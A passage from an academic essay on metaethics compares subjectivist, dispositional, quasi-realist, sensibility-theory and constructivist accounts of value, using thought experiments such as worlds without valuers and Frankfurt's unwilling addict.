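A simple subjectivist holds that something is bad in a world if the people there disapprove of it. The beating is bad in the first world but not in the second. The third world has no people, so the dog's pain is not bad there unless the dog's own aversion counts as disapproval, and nothing bad happens in the fourth.

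David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defends a less simple view. He suggests that values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. For Lewis, valuing something is roughly wanting to want it, and conditions are ideal roughly when we imagine as fully as we can what the thing would be like. Presumably something is bad if we would be against it in those conditions. The theory is subjective, because it analyses value in terms of attitudes, but people can still be wrong about what is valuable. If the people in the second world approved of the beating only because they had never imagined the dog's pain, the beating could be bad there despite their approval. In the example, however, we are supposing that they have fully imagined it.

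Lewis says the theory must specify, among other things, who "we" are. If "we" are whoever lives in the world being judged, the beating is not bad in the second world, and nothing is bad in the third, assuming that a dog can't want to want anything. If the third world had people, their response to the trapped dog would depend on whether they were like us or like the people in the second world.

Alternatively, "we" might refer to us with our actual dispositions, whichever world we are talking about. We would then judge each world by how we would respond to it after imagining it fully. We would be against the beating in the second world and the pain in the third. Whether the fourth world is worse for losing its meadow depends on whether, under ideal conditions, we would care about flowers that no creature will ever see.

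Quasi-realists also judge all four worlds by their actual attitudes, but they don't think "bad" means anything about dispositions. Realists say the beating is bad in the first two worlds whatever anyone thinks, and most would say the same of the pain in the third. Realism alone does not settle the case of the meadow, because a realist who thinks only pleasure is good and only pain is bad will see no loss when the rock falls.

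| Is what happens bad? | Our world | Everyone approves | Only the dog has a mind | No minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | Yes | No | No, unless the dog's aversion counts | No |
| Dispositional theory, inhabitants' dispositions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dispositional theory, our actual dispositions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if we would care about the meadow |
| Quasi-realism | Yes | Yes | Yes | A moral question, to answer with the attitudes we have |
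| Realism | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most realists | Depends on which things have value |

Only the first two views imply that there would be no value if there were no valuers. The other three can give the same verdicts about every world, so comparing verdicts will not show which of them is correct. They differ over why the beating is bad in the second world.

Lewis writes that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it "comes too close for comfort". One reason for discomfort is that the people in the second world may use "bad" as we do, for whatever the speakers would be against under ideal conditions. Their claim that the beating isn't bad is then about their dispositions, our claim that it is bad is about ours, and both claims are true. On this account, we don't disagree with them about the dog, although we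 seemed to.

Philosophers often bring the same charge of relativism against reductive realists, who reduce moral and other normative properties to properties of some other kind. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that reductive realists can answer it by making the same moves as quasi-realists, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If he is right, a follower of Lewis might be able to say, as Blackburn does, that the people in the second world are simply wrong.

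### Changing the judges as well as the world

Christopher Peacocke argued in *The Realm of Reason* (2004) that a theory like Blackburn's leaves value dependent on minds even if we always judge by our actual attitudes. He distinguished the attitudes from which people judge from the events they are judging, and pointed out that both can vary. Let B(1, 2) mean that the beating in the second world is bad when judged by the attitudes of the first. Since we disapprove of such beatings and the people in the second world don't, the results are:

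- B(1, 1) and B(1, 2) are true.
- B(2, 1) and B(2, 2) are false.

If we fix the reference of "we" to our actual attitudes, the first number stays at 1. B(1, 1) and B(1, 2) are then both true, and badness doesn't seem to depend on what anyone in the second world thinks. But we can also change the two numbers together, so that the people in each world judge their own world. The claim then changes from true at B(1, 1) to false at B(2, 2). Peacocke calls this the diagonal reading. He thinks it commits the quasi-realist to saying that the principle that inflicting avoidable pain is wrong is false in worlds where people don't object to inflicting it.

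Blackburn replies that B(2, 2) only describes what the people in the second world think. If somebody says that the Iraq war was justified from George Bush's point of view, we learn something about Bush, but not whether the war was justified. A quasi-realist can agree that the people in the second world don't judge the beating bad, and add that this is what is wrong with them. Peacocke's conclusion follows only if their judging the beating acceptable makes it acceptable, which is relativism.

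This is a good defence of quasi-realism, but it does not help the dispositional theory. On that theory, what people would be against under ideal conditions determines what their word "bad" is true of. B(2, 2) is therefore more than a report of opinion, because it also specifies what "bad" would be true of if its users had been different. Blackburn offers no such truth conditions for moral sentences, and he is happy to abandon theories that can avoid the objection only by inserting the word "actually".

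It may still seem troubling that our attitudes might have been different. Blackburn agrees that learning this sort of thing can undermine some beliefs. If we think something is impossible only because our minds happen to be unable to imagine it, learning this should make us less sure. But to lose confidence that cruelty is wrong, we would have to learn that it would have been morally all right to enjoy it, not just that we might have enjoyed it. We don't think it would have been all right. Blackburn is using our moral attitudes to defend those same attitudes, and he does not think anyone can avoid doing this.

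### Wrong because we disapprove?

Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, objects instead that Blackburn's reply treats "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". Blackburn then rejects the second sentence as a repugnant moral claim.

Berker shows that sentences of these two kinds are not equivalent. Suppose that we are always required to do whatever produces the most happiness, and that a particular act would do so. If it didn't produce the most happiness, it wouldn't be required, and if it weren't required, it wouldn't produce the most happiness. Both conditionals are true, but the act is required because it produces the most happiness, not the other way around. So even if Blackburn is right to reject the conditional about disapproval, he has not explained what it means to say that wrongness does or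 doesn't depend on our disapproval. The table above has the same limitation, since it shows which verdicts change when attitudes change, but not what makes any of them true.

Berker proposes a repair that uses the fact that people base some attitudes on other states of mind, as when a woman dislikes a man because she believes he is a liar. On this proposal, someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain expresses disapproval based on her belief that it causes them pain. If she says instead that it is wrong because we disapprove of it, she expresses disapproval based on her belief that we disapprove. A quasi-realist can reject this second attitude as conformist, and so can still say, as a moral claim, that the wrongness of kicking dogs does not depend on us.

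But a quasi-realist also wants to be able to say, "I disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong." If an attitude can be based only on another state of mind, she must mean that she disapproves of kicking dogs because she believes it is wrong. For an expressivist like Blackburn, to believe that it is wrong is to disapprove of it, so she would be saying that she disapproves because she disapproves. Berker calls this a terrible result. The quasi-realist might avoid it by denying that attitudes can be based only on states of mind. Blackburn's own reading of "because it is wrong", as pointing to the cruelty, would also avoid it, but then her words don't mean what realists mean by them.

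### Can quasi-realists have it both ways?

In *Mind-Independence Without the Mystery* (2011), Street argued that her Darwinian dilemma is a problem for quasi-realists as well as realists. Quasi-realists might have expected to escape it, since they don't think that our ancestors needed to detect any moral facts.

Street imagines two people, Ann and Ben, who have different moral standards but agree that there are independent truths about how to live. In Blackburn's version, Ben thinks kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone thought it was right. Ann, who comes from a less sentimental culture, thinks it would be all right even if everyone thought it was wrong. Street says that if quasi-realists can accept what Ann and Ben agree on, they face the same dilemma as realists. Since they can't explain why evolution would have pushed our judgments towards the independent truths, they must conclude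 that we are probably hopeless at recognising them. They could avoid this by giving up the claim that these truths are independent, but then they could no longer say that the beating in the second world is bad.

Blackburn thinks that Street reads too much into what Ann and Ben agree on. Two people can both believe that John said something true at breakfast while having different remarks in mind, and they don't need a theory of truth to do so. Ann and Ben likewise each stand by their present attitudes when they imagine having different ones. This does not commit them to a moral truth that might be impossible to discover, however much anyone reflected. Blackburn compares Street's argument to the sceptic's argument that because our senses sometimes deceive us, they might always do so.

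He prefers to consider one value at a time. He is practically certain that happiness is better than misery. Evolution and culture led him to value happiness more, so here they led him to a truth. He would say the same about sympathy, and he adds fairness, prudence and the ability to keep promises to the attitudes we can reasonably be proud of. We can criticise any of these by relying on the others, but we can't step outside all of them at once.

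Street had anticipated this reply and thinks that values differ importantly from physical objects. Creatures that didn't notice logs tripped over them, so noticing them was an advantage, and this explanation assumes that the logs were there. But creatures that valued survival left more descendants whether or not survival is valuable. The evolutionary story therefore supports our trust in our perception of logs but not in our values. Blackburn accepts the difference but thinks that Street shouldn't look to evolution for support for our values. He never claimed that the values of things explain our attitudes, so he does not need an evolutionary story that says they do.

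Enoch's defence of realism, described earlier, also started by assuming that something is good, yet Blackburn agrees with Street that her original argument succeeds against non-naturalists. So Blackburn needs to explain why he may assume that happiness is good if Enoch may not assume that survival is. Presumably he has to say that non-naturalists take moral judgments to describe a realm of facts, and so must explain how the descriptions came to be accurate, whereas he takes the judgments to express attitudes. His reply to Street therefore depends on a real difference between quasi-realism and realism, which became hard to find once quasi-realists started to talk about moral facts.

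Blackburn also argues that Street's objection would defeat her own constructivism. Street accepts that people can be mistaken about values, so she must accept that something might have been wrong even though they thought otherwise. But Street had already distinguished two kinds of independence in her earlier paper. An anti-realist can agree that a judgment's truth doesn't depend on whether someone makes that particular judgment, while denying that its truth is stance-independent, and so independent of all our attitudes at once.

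This distinction favours Street when applied to the second world. She can say that the people there would be mistaken if they had other values that counted against the beating. If they had no such values, however long they reflected, she could still condemn the beating by her own values, but she couldn't say that they were mistaken by theirs. The quasi-realist wants to say that they are mistaken anyway. Blackburn thinks that constructivists can't even say that the second world is worse than ours. This seems unfair, because they can judge it worse by their own values, much as he does.

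### Moore's unseen world and Routley's last man

Philosophers of nature have had a similar dispute, mainly about the fourth world. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine one world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and another that was just a heap of filth. Nobody has ever seen or will ever see either world. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. He was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, who thought it irrational to aim at producing beauty that no human could ever contemplate.

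Moore's readers may prefer the beautiful world because they enjoy imagining it, even though nobody inside it enjoys anything. This possibility makes our reaction to the example weak evidence, but it does not refute Moore. A woman who leaves money to great-grandchildren she will never meet may also enjoy thinking about them, but she is trying to benefit them, not to please herself. Moore thought that unseen beauty had very little value compared with the enjoyment of beauty, and by the time of his *Ethics* (1912) he doubted that anything could be good in itself without containing some consciousness.

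In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth, who knows that he is the last and sets about destroying every animal and plant he can reach, painlessly if possible. He harms no other human being, and no future generation will miss what he destroys. Routley thought that the man's conduct was plainly wrong, and that traditional Western ethics, which he took to give weight only to human interests, couldn't explain why.

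Even if Routley is right about the last man, it doesn't immediately follow that the forest has value. *The Trouble with Environmental Values* discusses the writer Robert Macfarlane, who went to Skye intending to climb the pinnacle of Sgurr Dearg but decided that it would be "impertinent". On the paper's interpretation, he respected the rock for its immense age, which is different from thinking that the world is better for containing it. Someone might similarly think that a hideous antique plate deserves careful handling. So the last man may be acting wrongly because he fails to show respect. Some philosophers count every favourable attitude, including respect, as a form of valuing. The paper replies that Macfarlane did value the rock in this broad sense, but that we learn nothing about his attitude by saying so.

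Rolston would deny that the fourth world has no valuers, since he thinks the flowers value the sunlight even if there are no minds. He also thinks the meadow has value as a system that produces and supports such organisms. On his view, something of value is lost when the rock falls, and no human being needs to be there to confer that value. Moore holds instead that the sunset is good without anything valuing it, so denying that flowers value anything is an objection to Rolston's account of organisms but not to Moore.

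### Where value comes from and what has it

The American environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott agrees with Hume that there would be no value without valuers. But he also thinks that other species can be valuable for their own sakes, not only because they are useful or pleasant to us. These claims seem inconsistent unless we distinguish the source of value from its locus, as Greaves and Read (2015) do in *Where Value Resides*, following Callicott. The source is where value comes from, and the locus, or bearer, is the thing that has it.

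The claim that all value comes from human beings does not imply that everything else is valuable only as a means to human ends, though people sometimes argue that it does. A mother who values her baby is the one doing the valuing, but she values the baby himself, not her own feelings or the help he may give her in her old age. A botanist can care about an orchid in the same way. A source of value outside human beings would not guarantee that anything nonhuman has value either. A realist may hold that value does not depend on our attitudes and that only human happiness has it. Such a realist would not object to the last man destroying the forest, but Callicott would.

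Callicott can condemn the last man even if the last man himself cares about nothing, because we can value the forest from here. But it is unclear whether the forest keeps its value once he dies and no valuers are left. Any orchid he spares loses its value at his death if an orchid has value only while someone in its world values it, but keeps it if orchids have value because we care now about what will happen to them after we are gone. Lewis faced the same choice over who "we" are, and we cannot settle it by distinguishing the source of value from its bearer. Rolston objects that if human beings supply all the value, none of it is really in the flower. His objection is stronger if the value disappears along with the human beings.

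Philosophers also disagree about which creatures can be sources of value. John O'Neill, another environmental philosopher, assumes for the sake of argument that only human beings evaluate anything. Greaves and Read reject this assumption, and they think that talk of sources and locations is misleading. In their view, value arises in encounters between living beings, but such talk encourages us to look for it inside either the valuer or the thing. They also reject O'Neill's view that people can settle ethical questions about nature independently of metaethical ones.

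However, Greaves and Read say that this kind of valuing requires creatures, such as human beings and some other animals, that are open to encounters in which they play no part. The fourth world has no such creatures. So although Greaves and Read want to avoid making human beings the measure of everything, they seem to agree with Callicott that the meadow would have no value unless minds like ours were somehow involved.

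Knowing the source of value also isn't enough to know what is worth valuing. A developer who values the meadow only as a site for a car park is as much a source of value as the botanist who wants to save its orchids. A realist can say that one of them is right. Callicott, like Blackburn, has to rely on his own attitudes to side with either.

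## Whether the attitude can be explained without the value

Projectivists say that Jane calls hurting the cat wrong because she disapproves of it. This explains something only if we can say what her disapproval is without using the idea of wrongness. If disapproving of an act is just thinking it wrong, projectivists have explained Jane's thought by citing the same thought.

McDowell (1987) gives the best-known version of this objection in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, where he first applies it to reactions that have little to do with morality.

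### Disgust and amusement

McDowell thinks projection suits disgust quite well. As with Mackie's fungus, it might explain the confused idea that rotting meat is disgusting whatever anyone feels about it. We can describe nausea without mentioning any property of "nauseatingness" in the meat, so people have a feeling to project. It can still be true that the meat is disgusting, provided we don't misunderstand what that truth amounts to.

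Amusement is harder. If funniness is what we get by projecting amusement, we need to know what amusement is. "An inclination to laugh" won't do, because people also laugh from embarrassment. We have to pick out the laughter that expresses amusement, and perhaps we can do so only by saying that the person finds something funny. A child has to learn to tell amusement from the other things that make her laugh, and McDowell suggests that learning this may be the same as coming to find things funny. The argument then runs:

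1. A projectivist explains the idea of the funny as the result of projecting amusement.
2. This explanation works only if we can identify amusement without using the idea of the funny.
3. We can't, because amusement is nothing other than finding something funny.
4. So projecting amusement does not explain the idea of the funny.

McDowell leaves the third line open. He complains that Blackburn proceeds as if nothing depended on it.

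A psychologist might hope to refute the third line by finding a pattern of brain activity that occurs only in amused people. She would first have to sort her subjects by whether they found the cartoons funny. This doesn't defeat her attempt, since people also had to recognise water by its look and taste before chemists could say what it was. But she would need some reason to think that the brain pattern constitutes amusement rather than just accompanies it.

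Several moral emotions seem closer to amusement than to nausea. Guilt seems to differ from other sinking feelings, such as a student's dread of an exam, because it includes the thought of having done wrong. Pölzler's worry, discussed earlier, was that an emotion can't cause a person's first moral judgment if it already contains one. McDowell's worry is that we can't even say which emotion we mean without using a moral concept.

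### Parents, children and siblings

Blackburn once wrote that realists think the moral features of things are the parents of our sentiments, whereas projectivists follow Hume in thinking they are the children. The realists he had in mind were intuitionists, who add moral facts to the world and a special faculty for detecting them. They compare this faculty to the senses but can't explain how it works. McDowell agrees that if intuitionism were the only alternative, we would have to be projectivists.

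McDowell proposes that the features and the sentiments may instead be siblings, with neither prior to the other. On this "no-priority" view, nothing would be funny if nobody had a sense of humour, but we also can't understand a sense of humour without the idea of the funny. He took the proposal from David Wiggins, the other leading sensibility theorist, who wrote that psychological states and their objects should be "equal and reciprocal partners".

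The choice affects how we can justify calling a judgment true. Blackburn and McDowell agree that we have to earn the right to do so. Blackburn hopes to earn it by ranking sensibilities and counting as true whatever the best ones would endorse. McDowell argues that Blackburn must then rank senses of humour by standards from outside humour, or he will rely on the judgments he wants to explain. Such standards are hard to find. Even kindness is doubtful, since plenty of jokes in bad taste are extremely funny. Blackburn has more options in ethics, where he can ask which sensibilities help people cooperate and live in peace.

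On the no-priority view, people may start from their understanding of what is really funny and use it to work out why one joke is better than another. They may also conclude that a man who laughs only when somebody falls over is missing much of what is funny. McDowell admits that they may just be dignifying their own tastes, but he doesn't think they must be. Similarly, in ethics we can use some moral ideas to criticise another, without having to suspend them all at once.

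This doesn't guarantee that any moral judgments are true. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that modern moral language has decayed so far that its users can no longer distinguish giving people reasons from manipulating them. McDowell accepts that if MacIntyre is right, moral truth is out of reach for now. But to find out whether MacIntyre is right, we have to look at the reasons people can actually give each other, and a theory of projection doesn't help us do that.

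The argument about amusement also doesn't show that explaining an attitude requires the value to exist. We can't describe a fear of ghosts without the idea of a ghost, but we can explain the fear without supposing that ghosts exist. Mackie could therefore accept that guilt contains the idea of wrongdoing and still hold that nothing is objectively wrong. He would lose only his explanation of where the idea came from. The argument is a bigger problem for Blackburn, who wants to explain what it is to think an act wrong by describing an attitude.

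### Colours, and what a thing merits

Sensibility theorists have to show how a feature can be tied to human responses and still belong to the thing, and they use colour as their model. Hume had compared vice to colour to put both in the mind, but McDowell and Wiggins use the comparison to show that values can belong to things. A tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in ordinary light. We can't explain its redness without mentioning how it looks, and we can't say how it looks without using the word "red". Even so, the tomato stays red in a dark cupboard, and anyone who thinks it is blue is mistaken. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell complained that Mackie failed to find values because he had modelled them on shapes, which we can understand without mentioning any experience of them.

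The comparison breaks down because a red thing only has to cause a certain experience, whereas a value is supposed to merit a certain attitude. In *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, Cuneo (2001) describes McDowell's moral qualities as dispositions "to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents". Laughing gas makes people laugh but isn't funny, and a tired audience may not laugh at a good joke.

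Blackburn illustrates the difference with Jonathan Bennett's example of phenol-thio-urea, a chemical that tastes bitter to some people and bland to others. If the people who find it bitter gradually died out, many of us would be content to say that it had become bland. Neither group is wrong about the taste. But Blackburn thinks that people who enjoy cruelty are depraved, and that this makes them bad judges of it.

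The word "merit" allows sensibility theorists to agree with him, but it is itself evaluative, and the comparison with colour doesn't explain it. Their account also seems circular. A joke is funny if it merits amusement, amusement is finding something funny, and amusement is merited when the joke is funny. Wiggins accepted the circularity because he wanted to clarify value by showing how it is connected to our sentiments, not to define it in other terms. That aim is reasonable, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to learn how value fits into a world described without it.

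López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds two ways to interpret McDowell's answer to Mackie. One vindicates realism about values but doesn't properly answer the argument from queerness, and the other answers the argument but puts realism at risk. The notion of merit creates the same kind of dilemma. If cruelty merits horror regardless of anyone's sensibility, this is the sort of demand that Mackie found queer. If it merits horror only by the standards of sensibilities like ours, the demand isn't queer, but cruelty's badness is no longer stance-independent.

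Colour may not be a good example of a response-dependent quality. Byrne and Hilbert argue in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?* that the view that colours are dispositions to produce experiences seems plausible mainly because of a mistaken picture of perception. If they are right, sensibility theorists would need another model, though the argument about amusement doesn't rely on colours.

### Blackburn's replies

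Blackburn had already considered the problem in *Opinions and Chances* (1980). If we project our reactions, he wrote, it is no surprise that the best words for a reaction are the ones we then apply to the world. Someone who finds an old house creepy may have no better name for the feeling than "finding it creepy". McDowell replies that the most natural description of a reaction need not be the only one. Projectivists can use another description if there is one, but without one they can't say what we project.

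Another reply is that moral emotions pass McDowell's test. Critics say that resentment is the recognition of an injustice to oneself, and so can't explain the idea of injustice. Blackburn answers that this equation can equally be read the other way, with the resentment explaining the thought of injustice. He also considers the equation too simple, because a woman may recognise that her employer has treated her unjustly without resenting it. Some animals also seem to have the emotion without the thought, such as a guard dog angry with an intruder, or a pet that throws its food around when its owners go out.

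This explanation is fairly convincing for anger but less so for guilt. Even with anger, a critic can ask what must be added to the dog's state to get the indignation of someone who has read about a corrupt judge. If the answer is "the idea that the judge did wrong", the explanation of the attitude again relies on the value.

Blackburn's most important reply is that the no-priority view leaves too much unexplained. We want to know why creatures like us, in the world science describes, moralise or find things funny. Saying that people laugh at certain jokes because those jokes are funny doesn't explain this. He also thinks no one has explained how a joke's being funny could influence our judgment, so that we wouldn't have judged it funny if it had not been.

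McDowell accepts the first of these questions. He thinks a sense of humour is more mysterious than an ability to see shapes, and that it would be obscurantist to refuse an explanation. The benefits of cooperation probably help to explain why we teach children to be fair. But he doesn't see why this supports projectivism, since we might be explaining how a sentiment and a feature arose together. As for how the truths could reach us, someone may be able to show that she wouldn't have thought an act wrong if she had lacked good reasons to think so, and that those reasons are good by the standards of moral thinking. Blackburn would not count this as an explanation, because his list of the kinds of fact in the world leaves out values, and McDowell asks where he got that list.

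McDowell is entitled to ask, but Blackburn still has the advantage in explanation. There were once animals with neither a sense of humour nor any idea of the funny. An account of how the two developed has to start with something those animals did have, and simple feelings are an obvious candidate. McDowell leaves room for such an account but doesn't offer one.

*Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complancency* (2005) discusses Blackburn's further charge that sensibility theorists are conservatively complacent. Blackburn separates the description a person responds to from the attitude they form in response, whereas sensibility theorists think that one state of mind can be both description and attitude. In *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn gives the example of men who see women as "cute". To criticise them, we need to separate the features they notice from their reaction, and then object to the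 reaction. If we treat cuteness as something they perceive, we seem to concede that it is there. But McDowell can criticise such men too, by using other evaluative words, such as "demeaning".

Blackburn also argued that sensibility theorists give in easily to relativism because they rely on a substantive notion of truth. *Quasi-Realism, Sensibility Theory, and Ethical Relativism* (2000) answers that the threat of relativism has less to do with truth than he supposes, and that sensibility theorists can resist it much as he does. The paper grants that both positions still face some of the threat.

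### Do feelings reveal value?

McDowell concedes disgust to the projectivist, but Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, doesn't concede even that. By "affect" he means the way we feel drawn to things or repelled by them before we form any judgment, and he thinks this is how we discover that they are appealing or repellent. On his view, people without the right feelings are missing something that is there. He starts with praise. It is dangerous for a new lover to ask "What do you love about me?" because vague, formulaic praise suggests that the speaker hasn't really looked, while someone who loves a person notices very particular things about her.

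A projectivist might say that our ancestors felt revulsion at waste and rotting carcasses, that this protected them from infection, and that they came to see such things as disgusting although nothing had been disgusting before. Johnston offers an alternative "Detectivist" story, in which the carcasses were already disgusting and our ancestors survived because they were attuned to this. He claims that neither story has more empirical content. Street would presumably object, as she does to other realists, that the germs explain why avoiding carcasses was useful and the disgustingness adds nothing. Johnston thinks this standard is too strict, because if we believed only in what the most basic explanations require, we would also have to stop believing that our ancestors lived among other animals, and the projectivist's story starts from that belief.

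Vultures are a problem for him, since they are drawn to what disgusts us. He replies that one environment may have many qualities, and that vultures may detect one that we can't. This is possible, but it is hard to distinguish from the claim that carcasses merely dispose vultures to feel one way and us another.

Johnston also points out that when we explain away one apparent value, we usually rely on another. In a story he adapts from Freud, a man desires a woman, feels that it would be wrong to want her only for sex, and resolves the conflict by deciding that she is wonderful. This explanation casts doubt on whether she is wonderful, but it depends on her being attractive. A projectivist will probably reply that it depends only on his being attracted to her.

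Johnston's main argument is about how feelings make actions intelligible. On Donald Davidson's theory, we understand why someone acts once we know what he wants and believes. In one of Davidson's examples, a man drinks a can of paint. Learning that he did it on a whim would still leave us baffled, though a whim would explain why someone picks one computer game over another. Johnston concludes that the kind of desire matters. Some desires make an action intelligible because they include a feeling that reveals something good about it, which would give the person a reason to act even if he hadn't noticed it. A projectivist can accept that desires differ in this way but will try to explain the difference by how they fit with the man's other concerns.

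Johnston says his preliminary replies fall far short of refuting projectivism. He also doubts that Blackburn would count as a projectivist in his sense if quasi-realism succeeded, because the world would then contain value.

### Values that follow from one's own standpoint

Street agrees with projectivists that valuing comes before value, but she thinks valuing makes some value judgments true. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street 2010) defines constructivism in terms of the valuer's practical standpoint. On her Humean version, something is valuable for a creature if its value follows from the creature's own values and the non-evaluative facts. *Nietzschean Constructivism* (Silk 2014) attributes a constructivist view to Nietzsche, who wrote that nature has no value until we give it some.

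Suppose a father cares more than anything about his son's happiness, and humiliates him at dinner every night because he thinks it will toughen him up. If the humiliation only makes the boy miserable, it follows from the father's own values that he should stop. He is mistaken, even though he is sure he is right and even though no value exists apart from anyone's attitudes. Street asks what the father's present values commit him to, whereas Lewis asks what he would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

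Blackburn would say that Jane is expressing her own attitude when she tells this father that he has a reason to stop. On Street's view, whether he has that reason depends on his values, not Jane's. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) ask whose point of view determines whether such a claim is true, which matters most when the speaker and the person she is talking about value different things.

Street differs from sensibility theorists in giving valuing priority over value. She mainly wants to explain what makes value judgments true, which is a different task from explaining where the idea of value comes from. So she may avoid McDowell's problem, even though she treats valuing something as taking it to be valuable, or taking oneself to have a reason. People can't accept a banknote as money without some idea of money, yet it is money because they accept it. Valuing might likewise involve the idea of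 value and still be what gives things their value.

### The coherent Caligula

An example from Gibbard shows a drawback of this view. He imagines an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. This Caligula wants to torture people for fun, has all the facts right, and has no other values that count against it. On Street's view, he has good reason to torture people. Constructivism can also imply that someone has too few reasons. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. If he is coherent, Street can't say that he has a reason to choose the ache.

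She accepts such results in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to a reader's comment on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), she answers partly by separating moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. We could then call Caligula's conduct immoral and still admit that he has most reason to continue. The rest of us, given what we value, would have excellent reasons to stop him.

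Real tyrants are seldom as coherent as the imaginary Caligula. They usually want to be safe or admired, which gives them some reason to be less cruel. Maclure's emphasis on shared history may also help to explain why we don't meet anyone like Caligula. But explaining why such people are rare doesn't give him a reason to stop. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard hope to find such a reason in the nature of practical reasoning.

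Blackburn and McDowell avoid the problem because neither derives Caligula's reasons from his values. Blackburn can say that Caligula ought to stop, and mean it as a condemnation. McDowell can say that torture merits horror and that Caligula is blind to this. Neither remark will move Caligula, but people who find Street's conclusion intolerable want to say that he has a reason to stop, whether or not anyone can persuade him of it.

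### Who could have such a response?

McDowell's test also bears on which creatures can value anything. If a pet with no idea of injustice throws its food around when left at home, it can be resentful only if Blackburn is right that resentment has a simpler form, which doesn't include the thought of an injustice. The answer may vary from one attitude to another. A dog can very likely feel sick without the concept of the disgusting, but it is doubtful whether anything could feel guilty without some idea of wrongdoing. Babies laugh at peekaboo long before they can tell a good joke from a bad one, and if amusement is just finding something funny, we may have to say that they are delighted rather than amused.

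Johnston doesn't require concepts for the feelings he describes. He thinks an animal can feel its surroundings attract and repel it before it makes any judgment. Street's basic evaluative tendencies don't seem to require concepts either, so a creature that had only these tendencies might still have a standpoint from which some things were valuable for it.

McDowell's argument rules out such creatures only for attitudes that contain an evaluative concept, and it doesn't settle what having a concept involves. If having the concept of a threat requires being able to ask whether an intruder really is one, a dog probably lacks it. But many dogs have the concept if they need only treat burglars and postmen differently, and calm down when a supposed burglar turns out to be their owner.

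## What it takes to value something: desire, caring and reflection

We need to know what valuing adds to wanting before we can decide whether a dog, a toddler or a man with advanced dementia can value anything. Philosophers often start with an addict who hates his addiction. He wants heroin so badly that he steals to get it, but he sees nothing good in taking it and would be glad never to want it again. It would be odd to say that he values heroin.

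The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced this "unwilling addict" in 1971. These are some of the conditions on valuing that would exclude him:

| Philosopher | What someone needs in order to value a thing |
|---|---|
| David Lewis | A desire to desire it |
| Harry Frankfurt | A desire for it that she identifies with |
| Gary Watson | A judgment that it is worth having |
| Christine Korsgaard | An inclination towards it that she endorses on reflection |
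| Samuel Scheffler | A belief that it is valuable, emotions about it that seem fitting to her, and a readiness to treat it as giving her reasons |

Frankfurt's main question was which desires are a person's own, and Korsgaard's was what gives people reasons to act, but their answers also work as accounts of valuing.

### Wanting to want

Lewis defined valuing as desiring to desire, and he reached this definition by elimination. The feelings that go with valuing are too varied for valuing to be a feeling. If it were a belief, it would be an accident that people favour what they value. That leaves desire, but ordinary desire is too broad, since an addict can crave heroin without valuing it. On Lewis's definition, the addict values the ordinary sober life that he wants to want.

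One of Frankfurt's examples is a problem for this definition. A doctor who treats addicts thinks he would help them better if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and sees no value in it. Lewis can answer that the doctor wants the craving only as a means, and that valuing requires wanting a desire for its own sake. But a man might want, for its own sake, a longing to read poetry. He values a taste for poetry, which may not be the same as valuing poetry.

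Frankfurt's condition handles the doctor's case more easily. On his original view, a person identifies with a desire when she wants it to be the one that moves her to act. The doctor wants to feel the craving but not to act on it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay clean, so he identifies with that desire even when he gives in to the craving. Frankfurt called a creature a "wanton" if it has no preferences about which of its desires move it to act. A wanton addict may be clever about finding heroin and have conflicting desires about taking it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt counted all non-human animals and children as wantons rather than persons. The notes call this somewhat stipulative, since we would presumably still call an adult a person if she had no such preferences.

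Appealing to higher-order desires also leads to a regress. Suppose a woman who grew up in a strict church loves dancing, wishes she didn't (a second-order desire), and has lately come to want to be rid of that wish (a third-order desire). If her love of dancing is her own only when a higher desire supports it, the higher desire seems to need support too, and so on without end. If some desire can be her own without support, we need to know why her love of dancing can't be. Watson argued that higher-order desires are still only desires, and that a person could be a wanton about those as well.

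The regress is less of a problem for Lewis, because he doesn't claim that the second-order desire is more truly hers. On his definition, her third-order desire is just a wish to have different values. But the definition also implies that she doesn't value dancing. Many people would say that she does, and that her disapproval is left over from childhood.

Frankfurt first answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question remains at any higher level. Later he proposed that she identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no tendency to try to change it. Satisfaction stops the regress because it is an absence of restlessness, not another attitude that needs support. Michael Bratman objected that people can lack this restlessness because they are exhausted or depressed. For example, an addict who has stopped struggling because he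 has lost hope doesn't identify with his craving.

### Judging, feeling and endorsing

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson took a person's values to be the ends she would describe, when calm and honest with herself, as making up a good and defensible life. He thought it was a mistake to look for values among desires. He imagined a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who has lost badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. Neither sees anything good in the act, even for a moment. In *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), Mogensen mentions another advantage of Watson's approach, which is that it allows for people judging a course of action worthwhile before they have any desire to take it. He also points out that forming higher-order desires requires no evaluative thought in principle, so Frankfurt's addict could side with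 one of his desires without thinking it better than the other.

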